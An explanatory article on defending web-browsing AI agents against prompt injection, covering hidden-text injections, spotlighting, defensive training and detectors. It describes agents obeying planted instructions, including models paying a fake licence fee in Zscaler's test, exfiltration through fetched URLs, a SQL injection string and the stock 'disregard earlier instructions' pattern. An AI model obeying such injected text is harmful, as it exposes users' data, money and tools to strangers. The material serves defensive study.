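# Filtering and isolating web content for AI models: prompt injection, SQL injection and the limits of read-only access

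## How prompt injection and SQL injection reach an AI that reads the web

Prompt injection and SQL injection both attack software that handles text from strangers. In prompt injection, someone with no authority over an AI model places instructions in its input, and the model follows them. SQL is the standard language for querying and changing a relational database. In SQL injection, someone supplies input that a database should treat as data, and the database runs part of it as a command. Both attacks matter for AI models that browse the web, because these models read pages written by people other than their operators and send requests to other people's servers. A model that browses this way is an agent, meaning that it uses tools, such as a browser or a search engine, over several steps to complete a task.

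### One page fetch, from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent for the opening hours of a museum. The model can only produce text, so to open a web page it writes the name of a tool and an address, and ordinary software around the model sends a request to that address. A server returns the page's code. The software turns the code into text, or into a picture of the page, and adds it to the model's input, the same sequence that holds the developer's instructions and the user's question. The model then uses this whole input to produce its next piece of text, which may be the answer or another tool call that starts the loop again.

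The loop crosses the boundary of the operator's system when page text comes in and when a request goes out to the server. The page text is untrusted content, meaning that it comes from someone other than the user or the developer. To attack through it, a person only has to publish something the agent will read. The danger in the request is its contents, which the model chooses and which may include the user's private information or a command for a database at the receiving end.

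### SQL injection and its cure

SQL injection is the older problem by more than two decades, and it has a cure. It arises when a program builds a database query by joining strings of text. A program that looks up a customer's balance might paste the name that the customer types into a ready-made command:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '[name]'
```

Someone who types `tom` gets Tom's balance. Someone who types `tom' or '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early, and the database receives this:

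```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

Since `'1'='1'` is true for every row, the database returns every customer's balance. The database is working correctly, because it received a single string and parsed it as SQL, and nothing in the string showed that a stranger had written the last part.

The cure is the parameterised query, also known as a prepared statement. The developer fixes the structure of the command first and leaves a placeholder where the name will go:

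```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The program then sends the name separately, after the structure of the command is fixed. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, explains that with the same input the database now looks for a customer whose name is literally the whole string `tom' or '1'='1`, so it finds nobody. This defence doesn't depend on judging whether the input looks hostile, so an attacker can't defeat it by making the input look harmless. OWASP strongly discourages the alternative of neutralising special characters in the user's input, because that method is fragile and differs from one database to the next.

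Parameterised queries have limits. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table name, column name or sort direction. For those, OWASP advises an allowlist, a list of the only entries that the program permits. Nor does a placeholder check whether the person asking may see Tom's balance. An attacker can type another customer's name, and the query will run as designed. OWASP therefore also recommends least privilege, which means giving each program a database account that can reach only the tables it needs, and can only read them if the program does nothing else with them. A developer also has to write the structure of the query in advance, a condition that is easy to overlook because it went without saying in 2010.

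### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published several experiments with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. He prompted the model to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to do something else, and the model followed that instruction instead. It did so again after he added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed calling the attack "prompt injection", after SQL injection. The parallel was close because developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and a user's text into a single string.

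Willison hoped that prompt injection could be fixed in the same way as SQL injection, by calling the model with the instructions in one slot and named blocks of data in another. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate slots for "instruction" and "input", and that injection through the input still worked. Separate slots don't prevent injection unless the system also keeps their contents apart during processing. Within the week, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. By April 2023, a note on the original post described "parameterized prompts" as extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

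In these early cases the attacker typed directly into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can inject instructions without using the application, by placing them in something the model will later retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a code library. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the victim is the person using the application.

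The main real-world system that Greshake and colleagues attacked was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. They put instructions in the comments of a page's code, which readers don't see, and the chatbot followed them. In one session, it got a user who claimed to be a journalist to give a name, then pressed the user to follow a link. The injected instructions specified only the goal of persuading the user without raising suspicion, and the model came up with the small talk itself. Bing Chat would end a conversation when a user typed instructions meant to break its rules, but it did not block the same kind of instructions when they came from a page.

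The group also built a mock chat application with a set of tools, including one that sends a request to any address the model supplies and returns the response. There, a compromised model returned to a simulated attacker's server for new instructions. In another test, the model saved part of the injection to its long-term memory, and the injection took effect again after a restart, when the user asked the model to read its notes.

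These are demonstrations without success rates. The mock tools returned prepared content, the models date from early 2023, and at least one attack, on a code-completion system, was much less effective in larger projects. Still, they show that when someone uses a model to read a page, text on that page can influence what the model does with the user's tools.

### Why the cure does not carry over

On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a familiar kind of fix.

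The argument is that a language model, unlike an SQL database, does not handle instructions and data differently. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. A parameterised query enforces this distinction. A language model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of a word, from all the tokens so far, and the developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's web page are all part of that one sequence. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter thinks of the CV as data, but the model processes the hidden line in the same way as the recruiter's request.

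*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference between SQL injection and prompt injection to grammar. SQL's grammar lets a parser determine where a value stops and a command begins. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they occur. Delimiters and role labels are good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

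Although a model only predicts tokens, as the NCSC argues, it can learn through training to ignore instructions in text marked as data, and models do learn this to a degree. But training doesn't guarantee it. A database never runs a parameter as a command, for a reason an engineer can inspect, whereas a trained model ignores such instructions only most of the time, for reasons nobody can fully trace. David C is similarly cautious, writing that it is very possible that these attacks "may never be totally mitigated".

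Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the point into a theorem. They require that a model's consequential decisions, such as refusing a request or calling a tool, depend on what untrusted text means and never on how someone encoded it. Then they imagine an observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

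P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the two never overlap. At the entrance to the model they plainly do overlap, because the word "write" becomes the same list of numbers in a developer's prompt as on a web page. So TV is below 1, and the guesser must sometimes be wrong. Pant and colleagues add two further premises. Untrusted text feeds into the computation behind the model's decisions, and a finite amount of training cannot certify the model's behaviour on an unlimited number of encodings. They conclude that no mechanism inside such a shared pipeline can guarantee perfect prevention.

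The theorem is weaker than it first looks. In deeper layers of the network, a word's representation also reflects its surroundings, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for those layers rather than deriving it. The nonzero error could also be tiny. The result therefore supports the NCSC on guarantees but leaves open how rare failures could become. It does not cover systems that enforce the separation by design, for instance by letting a program outside the model decide which tool calls go ahead. Researchers have also tried to separate instructions from data inside the model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving data tokens a different internal representation from instruction tokens.

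Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not prevent every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an agent that ignores every foreign instruction but still goes wrong because hostile data ends up in the arguments of its tools. For example, an agent that pays invoices could read a false account number on a web page and send money to the wrong place, even though the page contains no instruction to detect.

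### What the NCSC advises instead

David C suggests that developers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than treat prompt injection as a form of code injection. In computer security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix the classical cases, but David C argues that this one cannot be fixed. If so, developers can only make confusion less likely and less harmful, and keep language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

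Designers should assume that an attacker who reaches the model can use every tool the model has, and should limit those tools with deterministic code. David C quotes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A model that reads email from unknown senders should therefore have only the tools its owner would give an unknown sender. The rule is clear, but if applied strictly to the web, it would stop an agent that has read a hotel's page from booking a room with the user's card.

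David C thinks marking untrusted content as data is worth doing because it makes attacks harder. Blocking known bad phrases deserves more suspicion because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. So does any product whose vendor promises to "stop" prompt injection. Operators should log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. An attacker usually needs several tries, so a run of failed calls may reveal an attack early.

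In May 2026 the NCSC, Australia's ASD's ACSC and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The guidance gives web search as an example of how injected text reaches a model. Under it, organisations should never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

The NCSC's urgency stems from the history of SQL injection. Security researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but by David C's account it peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL without protection. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. Developers are now building language models into most kinds of application, but they have no equivalent default to protect against prompt injection.

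### How an address carries data

The threats described so far arrive in the web page. An agent's outgoing requests can also do harm, although people often assume that an agent that only reads is harmless.

Browsers send requests to servers using HTTP, and each request begins with a method, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit something. *URIs, Addressability, and the use of HTTP GET and POST* (Jacobs, 2003), a finding for the web standards body W3C, gives the rule of thumb that GET suits interactions that resemble a question and POST suits those that resemble an order. The HTTP standard calls GET "safe", meaning that whoever sends it is not asking the server to change anything.

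A GET request can nonetheless carry plenty of information. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, use this example:

```
GET /feed?q=foo&limit=10&sort=-published
```

The text after the question mark contains the query parameters, which here are a search term, a maximum number of results and a sort order. A POST request would put the same parameters in its body instead of the address, but the server receives them either way. The HTTP standard recommends support for addresses of at least 8,000 bytes, enough for roughly a thousand words of English.

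A read request can send data out. If an attacker has gained control of a model through a page, they can have it fetch an address on their server with the user's private details appended, then read those details in the server's log. Greshake and colleagues pointed this out in 2023, for search queries as well as direct fetches. Addresses can expose data even without an attacker. Reschke and colleagues note that addresses are more likely than request bodies to be logged, and that they also turn up in bookmarks.

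"Safe" is also only a convention, and a server can break it. Jacobs describes a mailing list that confirms a subscription as soon as someone opens a link. A mail program that loads links in advance would then subscribe its user without asking. In a worse case, an outsider publishes a link that triggers a function on another machine behind a company's firewall when an employee follows it. Jacobs holds the mailing list's server at fault, which seems right, but anyone operating an agent that constantly follows links still faces the risk.

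Finally, a web address may return a view of database records rather than a stored file, as Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022) note in *GET*, a section of the HTTP standard. If the site's developer pasted its parameters into a SQL string, as in the example of Tom's balance, the address alone can deliver a SQL injection.

A rule that lets an agent send only GET requests therefore allows more than it seems to. It also blocks some requests that only read data, because some services accept long searches only by POST. InfoQ (2026) lists the search engine Elasticsearch and the query language GraphQL among the technologies that use POST for complex reads. The QUERY method, a proposed internet standard since June 2026, would give such searches a separate request type, with the parameters in the body and a declaration that the request changes nothing. InfoQ expects its adoption to take years.

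### Three routes

The two crossing points and the two kinds of injection combine into three routes by which harm can travel.

An attack gets from a web page to the model through indirect prompt injection. Text written by a stranger enters the model's input, and the model treats it as an instruction.

An attack can pass through the model to an organisation's own database when the operator lets the model query the organisation's records. Willison was already using GPT-3 in September 2022 to turn plain-language questions into SQL, with a description of the tables in the prompt. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by protecting a query structure that a developer wrote beforehand. They offer less protection when the model writes that structure itself, possibly just after reading a hostile page.

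The requests an AI sends to websites can carry a user's secrets to an attacker. They can also carry SQL injection to an uninvolved third party's site, and some agents and crawlers have already sent such requests. The site's owner can prevent the attack by using parameterised queries, but the agent's operator cannot tell from the URL whether the owner has done so.

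## Cleaning and labelling a page before the model reads it

The software that fetches a page can clean and label it before the model reads it. Cleaning removes the parts that a human visitor would never see, which contain most known injections. Labelling marks the remaining text to help the model distinguish it from the user's request. Both methods need few resources, and developers can apply them to any page. However, cleaning doesn't remove instructions in the visible text, and a label only works if the model acts on it.

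### What injected pages look like

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common injections are on the public web by searching about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, most of them variants of telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. Tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so the researchers checked the matches, partly by hand, and found that fewer than half were actual injections. These 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000, and on only 285 hosts. Further cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, brought the total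 to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

The true number is certainly higher. A phrase search misses rewordings, most other languages and text inside images, and it can't find sites that show the injection only to AI visitors. Google got the same kind of false positives when it scanned Common Crawl in 2026. Most matches were educational material, such as research papers and security articles.

Only 13 of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues counted tried to extract secrets. One injection can have several goals, and 8,894 tried to disrupt the AI system, mostly by asking for random numbers or nonsense. Of these, 157 told the model to run commands, including SQL commands that delete database tables. In 4,093 cases the goal was to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text. In 3,096 it was to expose AI visitors, for instance by asking any AI that fills in a form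 to include a telltale word, and in 1,521 it was to promote a product, a source or a job candidate. Site operators had put about four-fifths of the Common Crawl injections on their own pages, so much of this is a dispute between publishers and the companies that scrape their sites. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of most of the affected pages, and two-thirds of those copies already contained an injection, so the dispute is also long-running.

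More than half of the injections (7,887) were in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of the page and a browser never displays. Another 2,892 were in comments, metadata or structured data (machine-readable summaries that sites publish for search engines). The remaining 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, they still found 2,939 of these injections, and 92% of them were invisible to a visitor. Most often the text was nearly the same colour as its background, underneath another element or outside the visible area.

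*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two fraudulent campaigns. In one, the attackers built a website that posed as documentation for a Python package and pushed it up the search results. They hid text far off the left edge of the screen, claiming that AI agents could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, and repeated the claim in the page's structured data. The same person or group had ten code repositories that linked to similar sites. Zscaler built a test agent with a payment tool, no spending limit and no real money, and ran it with 26 language models. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

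The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Near the bottom of the page were hidden instructions for models to treat the fake site as the authoritative one and rank it first. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page. These results don't separate the effect of the hidden text from that of a convincing disguise. Zscaler doesn't report that any agent outside its laboratory paid. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were for larger amounts and may have come from earlier frauds.

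### Cleaning a page, step by step

The agent in the earlier example is looking up a museum's opening hours. Cleaning software usually starts by parsing the page's code into a tree of elements called the DOM. This tree doesn't include HTTP headers, which the model doesn't need to find the opening hours.

The software can parse the code as the server sent it, or it can load the page in a browser, let its scripts run and use the resulting tree. If the museum's site uses a script to fill in the hours, the first method returns a page without them. The browser method gets the hours but also lets an attacker's script add text. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page whose script did this, decoding hidden instructions only after a delay, by which time a security scan might have finished. A cleaner therefore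 has to inspect the same version of the page that the model will read.

Next, the software deletes scripts, comments, metadata and structured data. Together with the loss of the headers, this would have removed 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, without the software having to work out what a visitor can see. It also removes some useful information, though not much. For example, a museum may publish its hours and ticket prices as structured data because machines can read that most easily. Many extractors also discard alt text, the written description of an image, which may be the only place where a page explains a chart or a floor plan.

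Removing invisible elements is much harder, because the page's code doesn't directly show what a visitor can see. In September 2026, Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI readers (*Hidden prompts in web content*, 2026). The text extractor dropped two of them, one in a comment and one in an image's alt text, but kept the other four as ordinary text. A visitor could not have seen three of those four. This kind of extractor ignores a page's styling rules, so it keeps white text on a white background like any other text.

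To catch such text, a cleaner has to work out how the page will look. Khodayari and colleagues loaded each page in a browser, waited 30 seconds, found the element that contained the injection and checked its size, position, colour contrast and transparency, and whether anything covered it. A cleaner that looked only for elements the code explicitly marks as hidden would have missed most of their cases, because only 281 injections were hidden that way, while 2,397 relied on colour.

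A stricter check for hidden text deletes more legitimate text. Many sites keep answers to common questions in panels that stay closed until someone clicks on them, and others include invisible text for blind visitors who use screen readers. A cookie banner can cover half an article. The study counted text as hidden when its contrast ratio with the background was below 4.5, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines set for normal text, and many pale grey captions fall below it. This did little harm in the study because the researchers already knew that the text was an injection, but a cleaner that applied the same threshold to unidentified text would delete the captions.

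The software can then normalise unusual characters. Unit 42 found a page with 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. Some had invisible characters between the letters. Others replaced Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, used a control character that reverses the displayed order of text, or encoded the text one or more times. Language models can often understand text disguised in these ways, but a filter that searches for fixed phrases can't detect it, so this step mainly helps any later filter.

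Cleaning also damages some text. Persian and Hindi need certain invisible characters for correct spelling, and Arabic and Hebrew pages have legitimate uses for characters that control text direction. Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones would ruin a page in Russian. Unicode compatibility normalisation, a common standard method, turns x² into x2 but doesn't replace Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones.

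Finally, the software converts what is left to plain text. This shortens the page, which saves money and helps models that accept only limited input. But a table of opening hours may become a string of days and times that no longer line up, and a crossed-out price looks like the current one. The conversion can also rejoin malicious instructions that an attacker has split across several elements, each harmless on its own, as Unit 42 describes. A phrase filter should therefore run on the final text as well as on the separate pieces.

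Khodayari and colleagues tested how a page's format affects whether models follow injections. They took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the page's full code, 1.1% with a "snapshot" (a structured text outline of the page as the browser displays it) and 0.2% with the server's complete response, including headers. Small models followed injections most often, in 8.0% of plain-text runs. According to the researchers, plain text removes the signs that someone had hidden the instruction, so the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page.

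That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is rough. In the larger formats, many pages were too long for some models. About a fifth of the runs with full code and a quarter of those with the complete response ended in errors. The snapshot had few errors and still did better than plain text, although it may have omitted some of the hidden text. The plain-text figure probably also understates the danger, since some of the 100 injections would have been in headers or comments that never reached the model in that format. It is safer to remove hidden elements before flattening the page, because afterwards nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

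### Giving the model a picture instead

Some agents look at a screenshot of the page, which removes most hidden text because the browser has already worked out what is visible. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a November test in which two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, had to prepare answers to an algebra quiz in a PDF file. One version contained an extra problem that was invisible on the page but present in the file's text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. A model that received only a picture of the page could not have read the extra problem.

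A screenshot leaves out everything below the visible area, so the agent has to scroll and take more pictures. It also omits the addresses behind links and the contents of closed panels, and a model may misread small print. Screenshots can also include text that cleaning software misses, such as words inside a photograph. Unit 42 found a script that drew its instructions as an image. A model may also detect text in a screenshot that a person doesn't see. Khodayari and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the browser maker Brave on such "unseeable" injections, though their own study did not test pictures.

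The table shows which injections reach the model in each format, for an extractor that ignores styling.

| Where the instruction is | Full page code | Extracted text | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP header | No | No | No |
| Comment or metadata | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Off-screen or fully transparent text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text in almost the background colour | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
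| Words inside an image | No | No | Yes |
| Visible review or comment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A system can also compare a page's extracted text with its visible text. If a sentence appears only in the extracted text, someone may have hidden it on purpose, and Khodayari and colleagues suggest treating invisibility itself as a warning sign. This would cause some false alarms because hidden text also has legitimate uses.

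### Instructions in plain view

Suppose a visitor to the museum leaves a review that includes an instruction for AI assistants. The instruction is visible to any human reader and uses normal characters in the same font as the other reviews. Every cleaning step will leave it in place, and a screenshot will show it.

In Khodayari and colleagues' Common Crawl data, 220 injections came from site users, for example in forum posts and blog comments, and 2,124 were in material that outsiders had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements. Some of these were hidden, but Unit 42 describes a site impersonating a betting company that put its instruction in readable text in the page footer, where few people look. An attacker may not need an instruction at all. The fake documentation site in Zscaler's report showed its payment options to human visitors too, so the agent would still have seen them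 in a cleaned copy.

A cleaner that deleted every sentence giving an order would also delete recipes, installation guides and the museum's advice to book ahead. Deleting only sentences addressed to AI would do less damage, but some of those are useful. Saxton found software documentation with an instruction for AI readers to fetch an index file first. The Unit 42 report opens with a request that AI agents not follow the commands it describes. Parsing rules can't distinguish such sentences from an attack, because that requires judging what they mean, which is what a trained detector is for.

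### Marking the text as data

Labelling leaves the words in place and tells the model where they came from. Researchers at Microsoft gave the approach its best-known name in 2024. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three ways of doing it. Each changes how the untrusted text looks and adds a paragraph to the developer's prompt, explaining the change and telling the model not to obey anything in that text. A line from the museum's page would look like this in the three versions:

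```
delimiting:   << Open daily from ten to five >>
datamarking:  Open^daily^from^ten^to^five
encoding:     T3BlbiBkYWlseSBmcm9tIHRlbiB0byBmaXZl
```

Delimiting marks only the beginning and end of the text. Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so the model sees the mark throughout. Encoding rewrites the text in a scheme such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Capable models can decode it as they read.

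For the test, Hines and colleagues wrote 1,000 documents, each containing a simple attack that asked the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without any defence, the attack succeeded at least half the time. A warning in the prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters roughly halved the success rate, while datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. In a question-answering task, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

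The methods also differed in their side effects. Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on four standard language tests. Encoding badly hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance because the model made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 performed well on most of the tests. Base64 encoding also makes the text a third longer.

Those results are for models from 2023 and an attack that did not try to get around the defence. The success rates also use a strict definition, under which an attack failed if the answer summarised the document as well as mentioning the keyword. Hines and colleagues describe weaknesses in the defences. An attacker who knows the delimiters can write a closing delimiter into the page and continue as if the untrusted text had ended, so they advise against delimiting. If datamarking only replaces spaces, an attack written without spaces would go unmarked. Some encodings can also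 turn disguised text back into a readable instruction. ROT13 swaps each letter with the one 13 places away, so applying it to text that an attacker has already put through ROT13 restores the original.

One remedy for leaked delimiters and marks is to choose a new mark at random for every request. If the mark consists of k characters from a set of N, the attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing it. With five characters from a set of 30, that is about 1 in 24 million. This makes the mark hard to forge, but it doesn't affect whether the model obeys correctly marked text.

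It's also unclear why marking works. Hines and colleagues suspected that it moves untrusted text into a different region of the model's internal representations, but said they didn't clearly understand the effect. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google study, examined a version that inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email. It concluded that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an injection, so that the model no longer processed them as the usual tokens. If that's right, marking does little to help the model identify who wrote the text, and the defence would probably fail against attacks in some languages.

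Delimiting is still used mostly because it's easy. *RAISED* (October 2026) uses it as a comparison defence, wrapping every tool response in markers. Another comparison defence repeats the user's task after each response. Neither requires changing the model.

### Training a model to respect the label

A label should work better if the model has been trained to use it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that structural signals depend on the model's ability to follow them, which is unreliable without matching training.

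StruQ, short for "structured queries", was an early training method of this kind. The developer puts the user's request in one type of message and the web page in another, with reserved markers around each. Good software prevents text from a page from producing a real marker, although an attacker can still write an imitation. StruQ trains the model on both clean examples and examples with an injection in the data, so that it learns to follow only the request. Its successor, SecAlign, shows the model a good and a bad answer to each injected example and trains it to prefer the good one. According to *LocalAlign* (2026), SecAlign made models markedly more robust than StruQ did.

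*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains how the latest version, Meta-SecAlign, builds its examples. It takes an ordinary request with some accompanying text and inserts a different request at the beginning or end of that text. The original model supplies both a good answer, written from the text without the insertion, and a bad answer, written in response to the inserted request. No human has to write or grade anything, so the method can easily produce thousands of examples.

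Chen and colleagues found a flaw in the training that follows. The standard method also keeps the new model close to the original one, so that it doesn't lose its other abilities. On an injected page, however, the original model is the one that obeys injections. Their alternative, published in October 2026, imagines an ideal model that behaves as if the injection weren't there:

p_ideal(answer | page with injection) = p_original(answer | same page without it)

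Here p is the probability that the model gives a particular answer. The ideal model doesn't exist, but the trainers can easily compute the right-hand side during training because they inserted the injection themselves and still have the clean page. They keep the new model close to this ideal instead. They also train it on stronger attacks, which another model searches for and refines.

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, use the same trick for each token. The model being trained writes an answer to an injected page, and the original model then scores every token of it while looking at the clean page:

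A = log p_original(token | clean page) − log p_trained(token | injected page)

Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Scoring each token separately helps when an answer is only partly good. If the model gives the museum's hours correctly and then adds a link that the injection asked for, a single grade for the whole answer is hard to interpret. With token scores, the hours are rated acceptable and the link gets a strongly negative value. In a test with attacks tailored to each defence, at least one of ten attempts succeeded on 94.0% of examples against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD.

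A related approach, the instruction hierarchy, ranks sources of instructions. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a set of training tasks, puts the system message first, then the developer, the user and finally the tools, through which the model receives web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it's compatible with the higher-ranking ones. Each task has a small program that checks whether the model followed the higher-ranking instruction, while another model keeps writing new messages that conflict with that instruction. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) generates training examples from pairs of text-processing instructions that can't both be followed.

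The two approaches differ in how they treat harmless instructions on a page. If a user asks an agent to set up a printer by following the manufacturer's web page, the agent must follow instructions on that page. The hierarchy allows this because the steps fit the user's request. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of the problem and train the model to ignore every instruction in the data. Their rule is simpler and easier to train, but an agent for the open web will often need the hierarchy's looser rule, under which an attacker can try to present an injection as a step in the user's task.

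Defensive training can also teach a model to rely on shortcuts. Early SecAlign models could learn where in the text attacks usually appeared, so Meta-SecAlign varies the attacks' position. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links defensive training to such shortcuts and reports that they occur alongside false refusals and worse performance on harmless inputs.

### Why a label is only a request

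A label doesn't separate instructions from data the way a parameterised query does. Reserved markers stop a page's text from being mistaken for the user's, and training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the page, but the model is still able to follow them.

Recognising an attack isn't enough either. Khodayari and colleagues recorded six runs in which a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, in some cases by switching to German or adopting the style the page demanded. In Saxton's test, however, all three agent set-ups that read the bin collection page answered the question, listed the four surviving instructions as untrusted and carried out none of them. Saxton still doesn't rely on models refusing, because "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". Once the agent has read a page, a separate program blocks any tool call that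 writes, sends or runs something.

Labelling also depends on knowing which text to trust, and Chen and colleagues assume that someone tells the agent this. A cautious developer can label a whole web page as untrusted. Labelling the parts of a page separately is harder, because the museum's own opening hours and a stranger's review of the café arrive in the same response from the same server, so they get the same label.

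## Detectors that screen pages for injected instructions

A detector is a separate model, or a set of rules, that checks whether content contains an injection. Unlike cleaning and labelling, it evaluates what the text means, so it may catch a hostile instruction in a visitor's review. But it misses some injections and flags some harmless pages, and because so few pages contain injections, its false alarms can easily outnumber the attacks it catches.

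### What a detector receives and returns

A detector may receive the page's code, its extracted text, a screenshot or some combination. It can't catch an injection that is missing from its input, and the format affects its accuracy even when the injection is present. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 18,350 pages. Half the pages contained an injection, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, judged 75% of the pages correctly from a structured text outline but only 59% from screenshots.

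Some detectors also receive the user's request, which helps because an instruction to enter a card number is normal when the user is buying a ticket but suspicious when the user only asked for opening hours. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) gave two general-purpose models the user's request and the output of one tool, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something else. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the models caught 54% to 78% of the injections in two sets of simulated agent tasks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors caught.

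Detectors often output a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a page counts as injected. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed attacks. Other detectors return a yes or no, sometimes with a written explanation, so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

A detector that checks each page before the agent reads it delays every step by the time it takes to run. Many designs instead run the detector while the agent works out its next action, and the software holds that action until the detector returns a result. If the detector finishes before the agent does, the user notices no delay.

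### What happens to a flagged page

The software can block the page. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that replaces the page with a notice telling the agent what happened, so that the agent can change its plan and inform the user. Without a notice, the agent might assume a technical fault and try again. The notice leaves out the injected instructions because the agent might follow them while explaining them to the user, and an attacker could use the explanation to improve the attack.

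The software can also cut out the suspicious passage and keep the rest. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, a 2025 paper on a filter of this kind, describes a false alarm. A user wanted to add the ingredients of a cookie recipe to a grocery list, and the filter deleted cooking instructions from the harmless file. This user needed only the ingredients, but someone who wanted to bake the cookies would have received an incomplete recipe.

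Another option is to ask the user whether to allow the agent's action or end the task. Anthropic, which develops Claude, uses classifiers to check for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements, and adjusts Claude's behaviour when they detect an attack.

It's safer for software to enforce the response to a flagged page than to leave it to the agent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in the classification test.

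### Three detectors for web agents

BrowseSafe comes from Perplexity, the company behind the AI browser Comet. The researchers used 100,000 anonymised tool outputs from a browser agent with millions of users to generate 14,719 realistic pages, some containing an injection. They trained on 11,039 and kept the rest for testing. All the pages contained harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields and code comments, because models trained without them simply memorised the vocabulary of attacks. Existing detectors also had trouble with these features, and average accuracy across more than 20 models fell from 90.2% on pages with none to 81.2% on pages with three.

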